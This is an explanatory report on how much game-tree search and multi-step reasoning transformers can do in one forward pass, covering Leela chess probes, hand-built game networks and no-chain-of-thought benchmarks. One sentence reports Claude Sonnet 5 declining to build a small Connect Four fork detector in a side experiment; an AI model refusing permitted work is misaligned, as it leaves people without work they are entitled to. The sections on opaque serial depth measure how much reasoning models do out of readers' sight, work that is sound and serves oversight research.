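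The network played badly on stranger boards. When White had up to four rooks and fifteen knights against a lone king, 9.8% of the network's moves were illegal, and only 13.8% were among Stockfish's top ten. The second figure is a harsh measure, since many moves win with so much material. The illegal moves are stronger evidence of failure, because a lone king can't give check, so White mostly needs to know how the pieces move. A general procedure for working out moves should have handled these positions. The network's knowledge evidently extends somewhat beyond its training data, but not to every position the rules allow.

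### Lookahead or a long pattern?

A commenter on Jenner's post raised an objection that applies to all the experiments on Leela. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 is good when the king stands on h8, another piece guards the king's escape square and a rook can reach the h-file. Further examples could teach it exceptions, such as that the move fails if a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the rook. The commenter calls this multi-move pattern recognition. Such a pattern also depends on h4, so disturbing h4 would harm it just as it would harm lookahead. On this account, the network stores the results of many past calculations instead of calculating.

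Jenner replied that the two descriptions lie on a continuum. A network could learn the knight pattern for one exact set of squares, for its mirror image, for any piece that lands on g6, or for any mate along an open file. A general tree search with no chess knowledge is at the far end. He places Leela somewhere in the middle, citing the attention heads, which do similar work across a wide range of positions.

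The commenter later tested the idea on 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move each. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half. If it had found the mates by calculation, its estimate of White's winning chances should have jumped when it found them, and longer mates should have been harder. Instead, it gave White about a 40% chance of winning in the mates it solved and 30% in those it missed, regardless of the mate's length, and it solved longer mates more often. Jenner thought the network had found many of the first moves by luck because the problems were too hard for it, and he noted that his own filter was meant to exclude such cases. He also said it was quite plausible that lookahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

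Part of the dispute is over what "internal lookahead" means. If it means computing a future move and using it to choose the present one, Leela has it, since the experiments locate the later move inside the network and show that the choice depends on it. If it means a general procedure that works equally well on positions unlike any in training, nobody has shown that Leela has one, and the results on strange boards suggest that networks like it don't. Cruz says that his methods can't settle whether he observed true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

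### Whether following a line counts as search

Some people have read the Leela results as evidence of search, a stronger claim than Jenner and colleagues make. In one online discussion, a writer cited the results against the view that language models are inherently bad at search. A chess player who goes by ChosunOne objected that a "line" in chess is a sequence of moves that is hard to interrupt, because most deviations lose at once. On this view, the network learns from the search program which lines tend to work and recognises how they begin, while the search program compares them. The writer asked why a network would follow lines at all except to compare them, but then withdrew the claim that the study was good evidence for search.

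The withdrawal was right given the evidence in that study. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but he describes how a network could look ahead without comparing them, by following one promising line and falling back on a safe move if that line turns out badly. In the corner trap, the network would work out that square 3 loses and then take an edge because it looks solid. Cruz's puzzles with two lines have since strengthened the case for comparison.

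ChosunOne's other argument holds up less well. It was that if transformers were any good at search, one would expect a chess program that did without tree search. Ruoss and colleagues had already built one that plays at grandmaster level against humans, though it does use a list of legal moves. Its strong play doesn't show whether it looks ahead internally, and Ruoss and colleagues did not check. Jenner and colleagues say only that it may have learned some lookahead, because it resembles Leela in design and strength.

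### From chess networks to language models

These results may not carry over to language models, first because the training differs. Leela and the network of Ruoss and colleagues both learned from the output of a search program, with a target for every position that reflected what the search found. Most text contains nothing like this. The results still count against the claim that the architecture cannot represent lookahead, because it doesn't matter for that claim where the weights came from. But the difference in training is a good reason to doubt that a language model would pick up the same ability by reading game records.

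Leela also receives the whole board directly, and every square can attend to every other, whereas a token in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. But the transformers of Ruoss and colleagues play about as well as Leela's policy network while using the one-directional design of language models. They read the position as a string of 77 tokens, with a separate token for each empty square. So the language-model design can support strong chess from text if the notation is regular and the training is good.

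It is unclear whether language models have learned anything similar. In the tests of Ruoss and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct fully solved 66.5% of the puzzles, fewer than their smallest transformer, which has only 9 million parameters but was trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Language models have not caught up by reasoning in text. *CHSM8* reports that C1-4B, a language model that reasons about positions in text, drew 12 of 1,000 games and won none against Stockfish set to a rating of 2000, which gives it a rating of about 1110. This is a weak test because its developers trained it on chess problems, not whole games. But *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) also reports that no known language model had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in language.

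The evidence from Leela doesn't fully cover the kind of lookahead tic-tac-toe requires. In Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the player to move has a winning line, and the network represents that player's own next move. In tic-tac-toe's corner trap, O has to reject a move because of how X will reply. The experiments on Leela found the least evidence about the opponent's replies, so they don't establish that a transformer handles this kind of lookahead well. But they do show that a 15-layer network can compute a move two plies ahead and use it in one forward pass, so a language model with twice as many layers can't be losing at tic-tac-toe merely because it is a transformer.

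## How much of a game tree one forward pass can compute

In principle, depth and width limit how far a network like Leela's could look ahead in one forward pass. Depth is the number of steps that can each build on the one before, and width is the amount of work the network can do in parallel within a step.

### Depth and width

Adding up eight numbers takes seven additions. A group of people with calculators can finish in three rounds by adding four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the final pair. More people don't help, because the last addition has to wait for the two before it. The sum therefore has a serial depth of 3.

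The number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps it can compute one after another in a single forward pass. More attention heads, longer vectors or a longer prompt let each layer do more in parallel, but they don't add layers.

A network uses both its depth and its width to search a game tree. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that if every position offers *w* moves, a tree of *d* plies ends in *w*ᵈ positions. In the corner trap, O has six moves and X has five replies to each, which makes 30 positions after two plies. A network could examine all 30 at the same time, because none of them depends on another. But it can't compute the value of O's move to square 3 until it has found X's best reply, which depends on what O can do next. Extra width lets the network handle more moves per position, but every ply adds another sequential step.

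One layer can do a whole round. Suppose we ask only whether O can avoid losing, and write yes as 1 and no as 0. On O's turn, the answer is yes if at least one of the next positions is a yes. On X's turn, all *n* of them must be. If *S* is the sum of the answers for the next positions, then

$$\text{at least one}=1-\max(0,\,1-S)\qquad\qquad \text{all}=\max(0,\,S-(n-1))$$

A feed-forward step can compute both formulas, for every position on a level at once. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) proves a similar result for logical expressions. One pass through a specially built transformer layer evaluates every bracket whose contents are already known, so an expression nested *d* levels deep takes *d* passes. A game tree with yes-or-no values is such an expression. But that network receives the whole expression as input, whereas a network given only a board must also work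 out which positions can follow.

### Three ways to play tic-tac-toe in one pass

A game of tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine plies, and the nine squares can fill up in 362,880 orders. Many orders lead to the same position, so there are only 5,478 positions, 4,520 of them unfinished. At most six plies and 266 positions can follow the corner trap.

The first way to play perfectly is to store the best move for every unfinished position. Garrido Merchán gives a unit that recognises exactly one board. The input *x* has 18 entries, two for each square, and each is 0 or 1. For a stored board *s*, the unit computes

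$$\max\bigl(0,\; x\cdot(2s-1)+z-17\bigr)$$

where *z* is the number of zeros in *s*. The result is 1 if *x* matches *s* in all 18 entries and 0 otherwise. With 18 input weights, a threshold and nine weights for the possible moves, each unit needs 28 numbers, so the whole table takes about 127,000 parameters.

The second way is to use local rules about wins, blocks and forks. Garrido Merchán's tic-tac-toe network does this with 15,781 parameters, including those for its 80 stored exceptions.

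The third way is to evaluate the tree level by level. The network has to represent every position that could follow and check eight lines for each player in each one. From the empty board, that means nearly 90,000 line checks.

| Method | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Stored table | One to recognise the board and one to output the move | About 127,000 |
| Local rules with exceptions | A few | 15,781 |
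| Level-by-level evaluation | Up to nine for the plies, plus a few to set up the positions | At least several hundred thousand |

The figures for the first and last rows are rough estimates, and a better design could lower them, but all three methods would use only a small part of a language model's capacity. The smallest model that Nagar and Tan trained on tic-tac-toe has 0.5 billion parameters, more than 30,000 times as many as the network that uses local rules. A lack of depth or width cannot explain why a model of that size loses.

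Search also uses the most resources of the three methods for tic-tac-toe. The value of a position never changes, so a network that evaluates the tree on every turn repeats work that it could have stored. For larger games the order reverses, because a table for Connect Four would need trillions of entries.

### Why a long path can be easier than a short game

In some problems, each extra layer doubles how far ahead a network can search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies path-finding, where a network receives a list of one-way connections between points and has to find a route to a target. The network writes out its route one point per token and backs up when it reaches a dead end. At every step, it has to pick a connection that leads towards the target.

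They proved that a transformer with *k* layers, for any *k* of at least 3, can tell whether a branch leads to the target within

$$1+2^{\,k-3}$$

steps. That is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. The doubling works because the network combines short routes into longer ones. If it knows every pair of points that are up to four steps apart, it can find pairs that are eight steps apart by joining two routes at a shared point. Their construction needs vectors whose length grows in proportion to the number of points, so the extra reach takes width as well as layers. They also warn that a longer horizon does not guarantee an efficient search in the worst case.

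The same trick doesn't work in a two-player game because O chooses only every other ply, whereas a traveller chooses every step. O can rarely force play into one particular position. Usually O can only force it into one of a group of positions, and X chooses which. To join two stretches of play, the network would need to compute what O can force from every position in the group, and the number of possible groups soon becomes enormous. Minimax avoids tracking these groups by working one ply at a time.

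Evidence from path-finding may not carry over to two-player games, because path-finding is a one-player problem. A transformer that plans a route 100 steps ahead in one pass may still have trouble with four plies of Connect Four.

### How much serial depth language models have

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, set out to measure how much step-by-step computation a model can do where nobody can read it. To be more precise than a count of layers, they break the network into operations on at most two numbers, such as addition, multiplication or taking a maximum, and define depth as the longest chain of operations from input to output. Pairs of numbers can be added in parallel, so a sum of *n* numbers has depth log₂ *n*, rounded up.

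Opaque serial depth is the longest such chain between two points that a person can read. In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, however long the chain of thought. For the open Gemma 3 models, they found these upper bounds at the longest prompt each model accepts:

| Model | Upper bound on serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
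| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a rule of thumb for a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *D* and a text of *T* tokens:

$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil+\lceil\log_2 T\rceil+17\bigr)$$

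For a model with 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 8,192 tokens, this gives 78 operations per layer and 2,496 in total. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32 operations. Redwood puts the depth of every open-weight model that reasons in a chain of thought at 17,000 or below, and reports that depth has grown little over the years. Looped transformers could change that, because their depth grows with the number of loops.

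By the same count, minimax for tic-tac-toe has a depth of only 21 rounds of pairwise comparisons, with four rounds to pick the best of nine values, three to pick the best of eight, and so on. But a model can't use its 4,490 operations freely, because most of them add up long lists of products inside each layer, so one level of the tree per layer is a more realistic rate. The Gemma figures are also only upper bounds, since a shallower way of computing the same function may exist.

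The definition also limits circuit size to at most a polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this limit, a giant table of answers would count as a shallow circuit for any function on a finite set of inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to conclude that a system does no serial reasoning just because someone could have stored all its answers. The limit excludes a table for chess, but a table for tic-tac-toe is easily small enough to count, so tic-tac-toe hardly needs serial computation under this measure.

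### Theorems about what one pass cannot do

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit without relying on any unproven conjecture. Their task is a chain of lookups through *L* tables in the prompt, where the result from one table, together with part of the question, gives the position to look up in the next. This resembles following a single line of play in which each move determines the reply.

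A transformer with *L* + 1 layers can do the task with very few parameters. A transformer with *L* layers fails whenever

$$H\,d\,p\;\le\;n^{\,2^{-4L}}$$

where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* the length of the vector that each head handles, *p* the number of bits in each entry and *n* the length of the prompt. The product *Hdp* is roughly the number of bits that a layer can deliver to one token. A model with a chain of thought needs only one layer, because it can write down the result of each lookup before starting the next.

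The theorem depends on the order of the text, because tokens in the tables near the start of the prompt can't attend to the question at the end. If every token could attend to every other, on the order of log *L* layers would suffice. Leela's network has this kind of attention, so the bound does not apply to it.

For real models, the bound has no practical force. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, solved the inequality for the shortest prompt at which failure is certain:

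$$n^{*}=(H\,d\,p)^{\,2^{4L}}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the answer has more than 10³⁴ digits. He treats the theorem as describing a bottleneck, not predicting how models in use behave. A critic can cite it to show that adding a layer can help in a way that extra width can't efficiently replace, but not to explain a loss on a 3×3 board.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask what a trained model can still do without its chain of thought. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach, meaning a circuit whose depth stays fixed while the input grows. A forward pass is such a circuit, provided the numbers inside the network don't become much more precise as the input lengthens. They prove three things for every such transformer, however its developers trained it:

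- If something that doesn't depend on the content of the chain replaces it, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below.
- If a model's accuracy is above the ceiling, no shallow computation could have written its chains, even approximately.
- Once the chain is finished, a shallow circuit can read the answer from it, so the serial work has already happened.

These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't rule out 100% accuracy on a fixed board, where a large enough lookup table can achieve it. They would matter for a game played on ever larger boards if computing good moves were inherently serial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a related problem, planning when outcomes are partly random, which low-depth circuits can't solve in general if widely believed conjectures hold.

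Experiments by He and colleagues show the effect of depth on inputs short enough for small networks to handle. Each input is a list of rotations drawn from a set of 60, and the model has to give their combined effect. Without writing out intermediate results, a two-layer transformer kept track of about the first 8 rotations, a four-layer one about 30 and an eight-layer one about 110. The networks received the correct running result at every position during training, so poor feedback doesn't explain these limits. Networks that wrote out each running result were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations.

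The reach grew almost fourfold each time the number of layers doubled. This may be because rotations, like additions, can be combined in any grouping, so a network can merge neighbouring pairs in parallel. The levels of a game tree can't be merged this way, so these figures can't be converted into plies.

### Why filler tokens add width

If written reasoning helps a model, meaningless tokens might too, because the network runs once for each token. *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, a 2024 study of small transformers, found that rows of dots helped with some problems, including 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to a target. A network can check many triples at the same time, and each dot gives it another place to do so.

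The dots did not help models trained on chains in which each step depends on the result of the last. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) attributes this to the parallel structure of filler-token computation. Since the dots are the same whatever the network computes, a later pass gets no information from reading them. He and colleagues describe filler tokens as adding "width and not depth".

In the corner trap, six filler dots could give the network room to examine O's six moves separately, but they wouldn't reduce the number of sequential steps needed to find X's best reply to each move. Writing out a line such as "if 3, then X takes 7" does leave fewer steps for the next pass, because that pass starts from the result.

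### Games with weights written by hand

Garrido Merchán's tic-tac-toe network is one of ten in his study of how well networks can play games in a single forward pass without training. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, wrote the weights from the rules of each game and could run code as it worked. As with tic-tac-toe, it could store the right move for positions where the network's rules for choosing moves would pick a wrong one.

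Six networks play perfectly, which he confirmed by checking every position against a separately written solver.

| Game | Positions | Stored exceptions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles of up to 7 | 512 | 0 | 4,323 |
| Wythoff's game, two piles of up to 7 | 64 | 57 | 3,786 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | 15,781 |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 × 2 boxes | 4,095 | 556 | 16,924 |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5 board, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 | 62,363 |
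| Othello, 4 × 4 board | 53,651 | 2,537 | 139,361 |

Nim shows that a deep tree doesn't always require deep computation. A game can last 21 plies, but a player needs only to write the pile sizes in binary and check whether each digit position contains an even number of 1s. If every one does, the player to move is lost against best play. The network computes this with the identity

$$\text{XOR}(a,b)=\max(0,\,a+b)-2\max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

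which gives 1 when exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1. Wythoff's game, in which a player may also take the same number from both piles, has a formula too, but it involves the golden ratio. Garrido Merchán argues that no fixed set of his units can compute it for piles of every size, so the network stores almost every position.

A table of exceptions isn't feasible for full-size Connect Four or Othello, so these networks rely on rules alone. The Connect Four network won more than 99% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and the Othello network won 86% to 88%. Both lost all 800 games against opponents that search a few plies.

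The last two games are chess endgames in which White has a king and a rook, or a king and a queen, against a lone king. Garrido Merchán tested the network on every position in which White could checkmate in one move, then had it play 3,000 full games per endgame against a defender that always chose the reply worst for the network.

| | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in one move found | 84.9% | 100% |
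| Moves that brought checkmate closer | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Full games won | 0.57% | 9.13% |
| Longest win with best play | 16 moves | 10 moves |

The first and third rows measure different things, so the fall from 84.9% to 0.57% does not reflect a decline in a single skill. The rook network gave its rook away in 58.5% of the games, which is a failure of simple tactics. The queen network is the better evidence about planning. It never lost its queen or allowed a stalemate, and it found every immediate checkmate. But in about 91% of its games, it made safe moves without progress until the game reached the limit of three times the length of the longest possible win.

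### How much the defeat by search proves

Garrido Merchán's abstract describes the winning opponent as the same evaluation with two plies of search added, and concludes that the gap lies "in the architecture itself". But according to the experiments section, the opponents used evaluations written separately from the networks' own, and they searched four plies in Connect Four and three in Othello. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of search, and some of the opponents' advantage could come from a better evaluation.

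Other models' attempts to build the same networks also gave less extreme results. Claude Opus 5 built a Connect Four network that won 33% of its games against a two-ply search and 27% against a four-ply search. A second attempt by Claude Sonnet 5 won between 12% and 21% against a six-ply search. In Othello, a Grok model's network split 40 games evenly with a two-ply search, but the version that the same model rebuilt with more effort lost all 40. Search had a large advantage in almost every comparison, though the size of that advantage varied a lot between builders.

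Claude Opus 5 also produced the result that changed how Garrido Merchán interprets the limit. It replaced the rules in the endgame networks with a stored record of how far each position is from checkmate. The new networks forced checkmate from all 175,168 rook positions in at most 16 moves, and from all 144,508 queen positions in at most 10. Claude Opus 5's rule-based networks could force checkmate from only 8.66% of the rook positions and 29.16% of the queen positions.

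So a feed-forward network can represent perfect play in both endgames. But none of the attempts produced a small set of rules that plays perfectly without someone solving the endgame first. Garrido Merchán therefore concludes that the limit applies to deriving a compact circuit, not to what the architecture can represent.

The stored exceptions also complicate the comparison between the games, because five of the six perfect networks have them and the rule-based endgame networks don't. Claude Opus 5 measured its rules alone in three of the small games, where they chose correctly in 91% to 99% of positions. That is much better than rules alone do in the endgames, but the step from good to perfect play came from solving the games in advance.

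Failing to derive a compact circuit is also weak evidence that none exists. The language models wrote down rules they could state and check, but training can find weights that nobody knows how to explain. For example, Leela's network learned to use later moves without anyone specifying how.

### Unrolling a short search into layers

Garrido Merchán argues that a feed-forward network can't search because it can't run repeatedly on its own output. That is true of search to an unlimited depth, but a four-ply search has a fixed number of steps, and a builder could give each ply its own layers, as in the level-by-level method for tic-tac-toe. The networks in the study don't do this. In a side experiment without code execution, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to build even a two-ply fork detector for a small Connect Four board, in one case on the grounds that the circuit was too error-prone to check by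 hand.

In full-size Connect Four, the network's width would limit an unrolled four-ply search long before its number of layers did. Four plies give up to 2,401 lines of play, and the board has 69 places to make four in a row, so checking every final position takes about 166,000 tests. The 32-layer model described earlier has only 4,096 numbers in each token's vector. It would have to spread the lines over many tokens, reuse intermediate results, or follow fewer lines.

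Search programs reduce this computation by pruning. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it skips the other replies to that move. But it has to find the refutation first, so pruning requires less width but more serial steps, and a forward pass has few serial steps. A network that examines all its lines at the same time therefore gains little from pruning. It can save width only by guessing in advance which moves to examine, and if it guesses wrong, it misses the move that beats it.

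## How much reasoning language models do without writing it down

The serial depth that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated is an upper bound, and training may leave much of it unused. To measure how much reasoning a language model does in its layers, researchers prevent it from writing a chain of thought and record which problems it can still solve. They tell the model to answer immediately, cap the length of its reply, or begin the reply themselves with "Answer:" so that the answer must come next. With a reasoning model, they must also turn off the separate reasoning phase. If the model is closed, they can only use the provider's setting and trust that it works.

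### A horizon in minutes

The score on such a test depends on how hard the problems are, so researchers need a scale of difficulty. One scale is the time a skilled person takes to solve each problem. Another is the number of tokens that some other model writes when it is allowed to reason. The researchers then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. For a problem that takes a person *t* minutes, a common choice is

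$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer and *β* sets how quickly accuracy falls as problems get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly 50%, and *h* is the model's no-CoT time horizon.

In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, measured this horizon on easy mathematics problems and estimated it at about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A broader study in June 2026, covering 14 models and 43 benchmarks, estimated it at about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. That corresponds to problems on which the reasoning model o3-mini writes about 1,500 tokens. The study also found that the horizon doubles roughly every year. Because the two studies used different problems, their figures don't show that Opus 4.5 is ahead of the newer GPT-5.5.

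The human times are a weak point because Greenblatt had a language model estimate them for each problem instead of timing people. If every estimate were double the true time, the true horizon would be half the reported one, but the doubling time would be the same because the error would scale every horizon equally. Errors that differed between short and long problems would distort both the horizon and the doubling time.

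Human minutes may also be the wrong unit. Someone multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper spends most of the time writing digits and carrying, which a network may handle in parallel. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right with no written reasoning. It got almost no problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations right, though many people would probably need at least as long for the multiplication. So we can't tell from one time horizon averaged over many kinds of problem how the model will do on a particular kind, such as board positions.

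A model can also make many errors on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. Suppose that *h* is 3 minutes, *β* is 1, and a person needs 20 seconds to choose a tic-tac-toe move. The formula gives the model a 90% chance of a correct move, so over four moves it would make at least one mistake in about a third of its games. If *β* were 2, that share would fall to about 5%. A model with a horizon of several minutes can therefore still lose at tic-tac-toe fairly often if its curve is shallow enough.

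### Chess without written analysis

Most chess tests of language models let the models write before answering. *ChessQA* (2025), a benchmark of chess understanding, compares models with "thinking" on and off, but the non-thinking models could still write up to 8,192 tokens. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 76.7% of 900 puzzles, writing an average of about 12,200 tokens per puzzle, while the chat version, gpt-5-chat, solved 38.3% with an average of 925. Both papers compare shorter and longer written analysis, so neither measures what a model can do in a single pass.

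In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues trained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, only on chess moves. They then trained some further on puzzle solutions alone, and others on solutions preceded by a written set of possible continuations. Training on solutions alone raised the share of puzzles solved on the first try at every model size, so the models could improve without written analysis. With 16 tries per puzzle, the larger models did better if they had learned to write out continuations first, especially on harder puzzles.

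Even these direct answers take more than one forward pass. Each chess move consists of four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square where it lands, and a marker for special cases such as check. A model can pick a piece in the first pass and work out its destination two passes later, when the piece and starting square are already in the text. A tic-tac-toe answer such as "2" is a single token, so the model has to choose the whole move in one pass.

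Solving a chess puzzle doesn't show that a model looked far ahead. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image and video models, sorted about 10,000 puzzles by the shallowest search depth at which Stockfish finds the answer. Depth 1 was enough for 7,748 of them, though this can involve looking more than one ply ahead because Stockfish follows captures beyond its nominal depth. A simple one-ply rule found the right first move in 42.3% of the depth-1 puzzles and in about 19% to 24% of the deeper ones. A model could therefore get a respectable overall score with very little lookahead, so researchers can learn more from puzzle results by grouping them by depth.

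### Counting the steps in a path

Path-finding allows a more exact measurement because the experimenter sets how many steps the answer requires. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central point. The model receives the connections and the endpoint of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch.

Suppose the branches are S–a–b–c and S–d–e–f, and the target is f. Both branches look the same from S, so the model has to find that f connects to e and that e connects to d, which makes d the answer. Xu and colleagues call this a depth of three. It takes two lookups, and the second depends on the first. They excluded depth two because a model can solve it by copying the target's neighbour.

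They counted a model as capable at a given depth if it beat random guessing by a clear statistical margin for at least one number of branches, which is much easier than solving half the problems.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
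| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | A few worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

Every model had to answer without written reasoning, and the group set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to "none". Larger models handled many branches much better than the small transformer did, but managed only slightly more depth. Models failed on a graph of 13 points with two long branches but solved larger graphs with short branches, so the number of points wasn't the obstacle.

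Some fine-tuned models solved problems deeper than those they had trained on, up to depth eight, though none learned to solve such problems when trained only on them. When the models made errors at these depths, they often chose a point on the correct branch other than the first one, such as e instead of d in the example. They seem to have traced back from the target and stopped too early. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write each backward step solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest tested, after only 20 training updates.

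These depths are far below the 129 steps that ten layers can handle in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. That construction joins short routes, but the attention patterns in Xu and colleagues' small transformer suggest that it worked backward along the path, taking later steps in later layers. If language models do the same, each extra step requires more layers, in addition to those needed to read the graph and produce the answer. The finding covers only one kind of puzzle, and GPT-5.4 might have done better with fine-tuning, which OpenAI does not offer for it.

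### Accuracy falls as problems need more steps

In August 2026, Kurtulush looked for the same pattern in ordinary benchmarks by giving three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same questions under two conditions. In one, the model answered directly, with a limit of 32 tokens on most tests. In the other, it could reason in up to 2,048 tokens.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of harder ones, written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science, it raised accuracy by 0 to 4.6 points. The table groups the mathematics problems by a rough count of their steps, using the number of calculator steps in the solution for GSM8K and the number of equations for MATH. It shows the percentage of problems the largest model answered correctly.

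| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, written | MATH, direct | MATH, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

As the number of steps grows, accuracy drops sharply when models answer directly but barely changes when they write out their reasoning. If the longer problems were harder in every way, accuracy should fall in both columns. The last GSM8K figures come from only 14 problems, so 7.1% means one correct answer, but the drop for direct answers is already steep at four to six steps, where there are 294 problems.

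To check whether the models had memorised answers, Kurtulush ran them on GSM-Symbolic, a version of the test with different names and numbers. The accuracy gap between answers with written reasoning and direct answers stayed at about 60 to 65 points. Direct accuracy changed little for the two smaller models, but Qwen-2.5-32B's fell from 39.9% to 30.4%. Memorisation therefore probably accounts for some of that model's direct answers but not for the gap. The check can't rule out that the models learned which calculation goes with which story, because the new problems keep the old templates.

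The short limit doesn't guarantee a single pass either, as Kurtulush acknowledges. A model may be able to fit a small calculation into 32 tokens, or into the 64 he allowed on MATH, so his direct scores may overstate what one pass can do. A model that writes more also does more computation in total, so his experiment can't show whether the model benefits from reading its own intermediate results or only from the extra passes.

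### Dots, counting and repeated questions

Filler tokens separate those two benefits because they give the model extra passes but no intermediate results to read. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* reviews early tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering immediately. In 2025, Greenblatt found that newer models do better with filler, and also when the prompt repeats the problem several times.

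Repeating a problem could help because a token can attend only to earlier text. If the question comes at the end, the network processes all the facts before it reaches the question. In the second copy, it can process each fact with the question already in context. For a board game, a second copy of the board would let the network process the top row using information from the bottom row.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had special training in long reasoning. The researchers placed filler (dots, consecutive numbers or letters) between the question and the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no filler and with an amount that helped.

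| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Name a letter in a word that the model must first recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

A typical item in the first row is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The chain of equations is the most interesting case because each result depends on the one before. Dots add no depth, so a model that solves a chain only with dots has enough layers for it and failed without them for some other reason. It may have lacked room to hold the intermediate values or carried out the steps unreliably.

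Brauer and colleagues then converted the vectors in the models' intermediate layers into token scores, as if the network had stopped there. In the addition task, the first recalled number appeared over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing.

To test whether the model used the information in its internal state over the dots, researchers ran pairs of questions that differed only in the recalled fact, and replaced that state in one run with the state from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. So the state over the dots affects the answer, though the model can also reach its answer in other ways.

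But filler doesn't always help by adding computation. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. On four-digit multiplication, the kinds that hurt most with no examples in the prompt helped most with five or ten. With no examples, the benefit remained even when they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, so the model can't have been using the filler to work out the answer. In Qwen3.5-397B, filler made of words such as animal names cut multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped using the short answer format. Across their 13 models, the largest gain was 13 points, and some models gained nothing.

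A gain from filler can reflect better elicitation, more computation, or both. The same uncertainty affects any horizon measured with repeated problems, since the best prompt for one model may work poorly for another.

### Two facts and the step between them

Without a chain of thought, models sometimes fail at questions that take only two steps. In one of Brauer and colleagues' questions, the model has to name the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. It must recall the capital, Chandigarh, and then take its last letter. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the unstated middle item, here Chandigarh, the bridge entity. Models often know both facts separately but still get the combined question wrong, which is called the compositionality gap.

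Correct answers can also mislead, because a model may have learned the combination directly instead of working through the steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly guess the United States because her name and that country often occur together. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

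*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out memorized answers more firmly by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. So they can do some two-step reasoning internally, but learning two facts does not guarantee that they can combine them.

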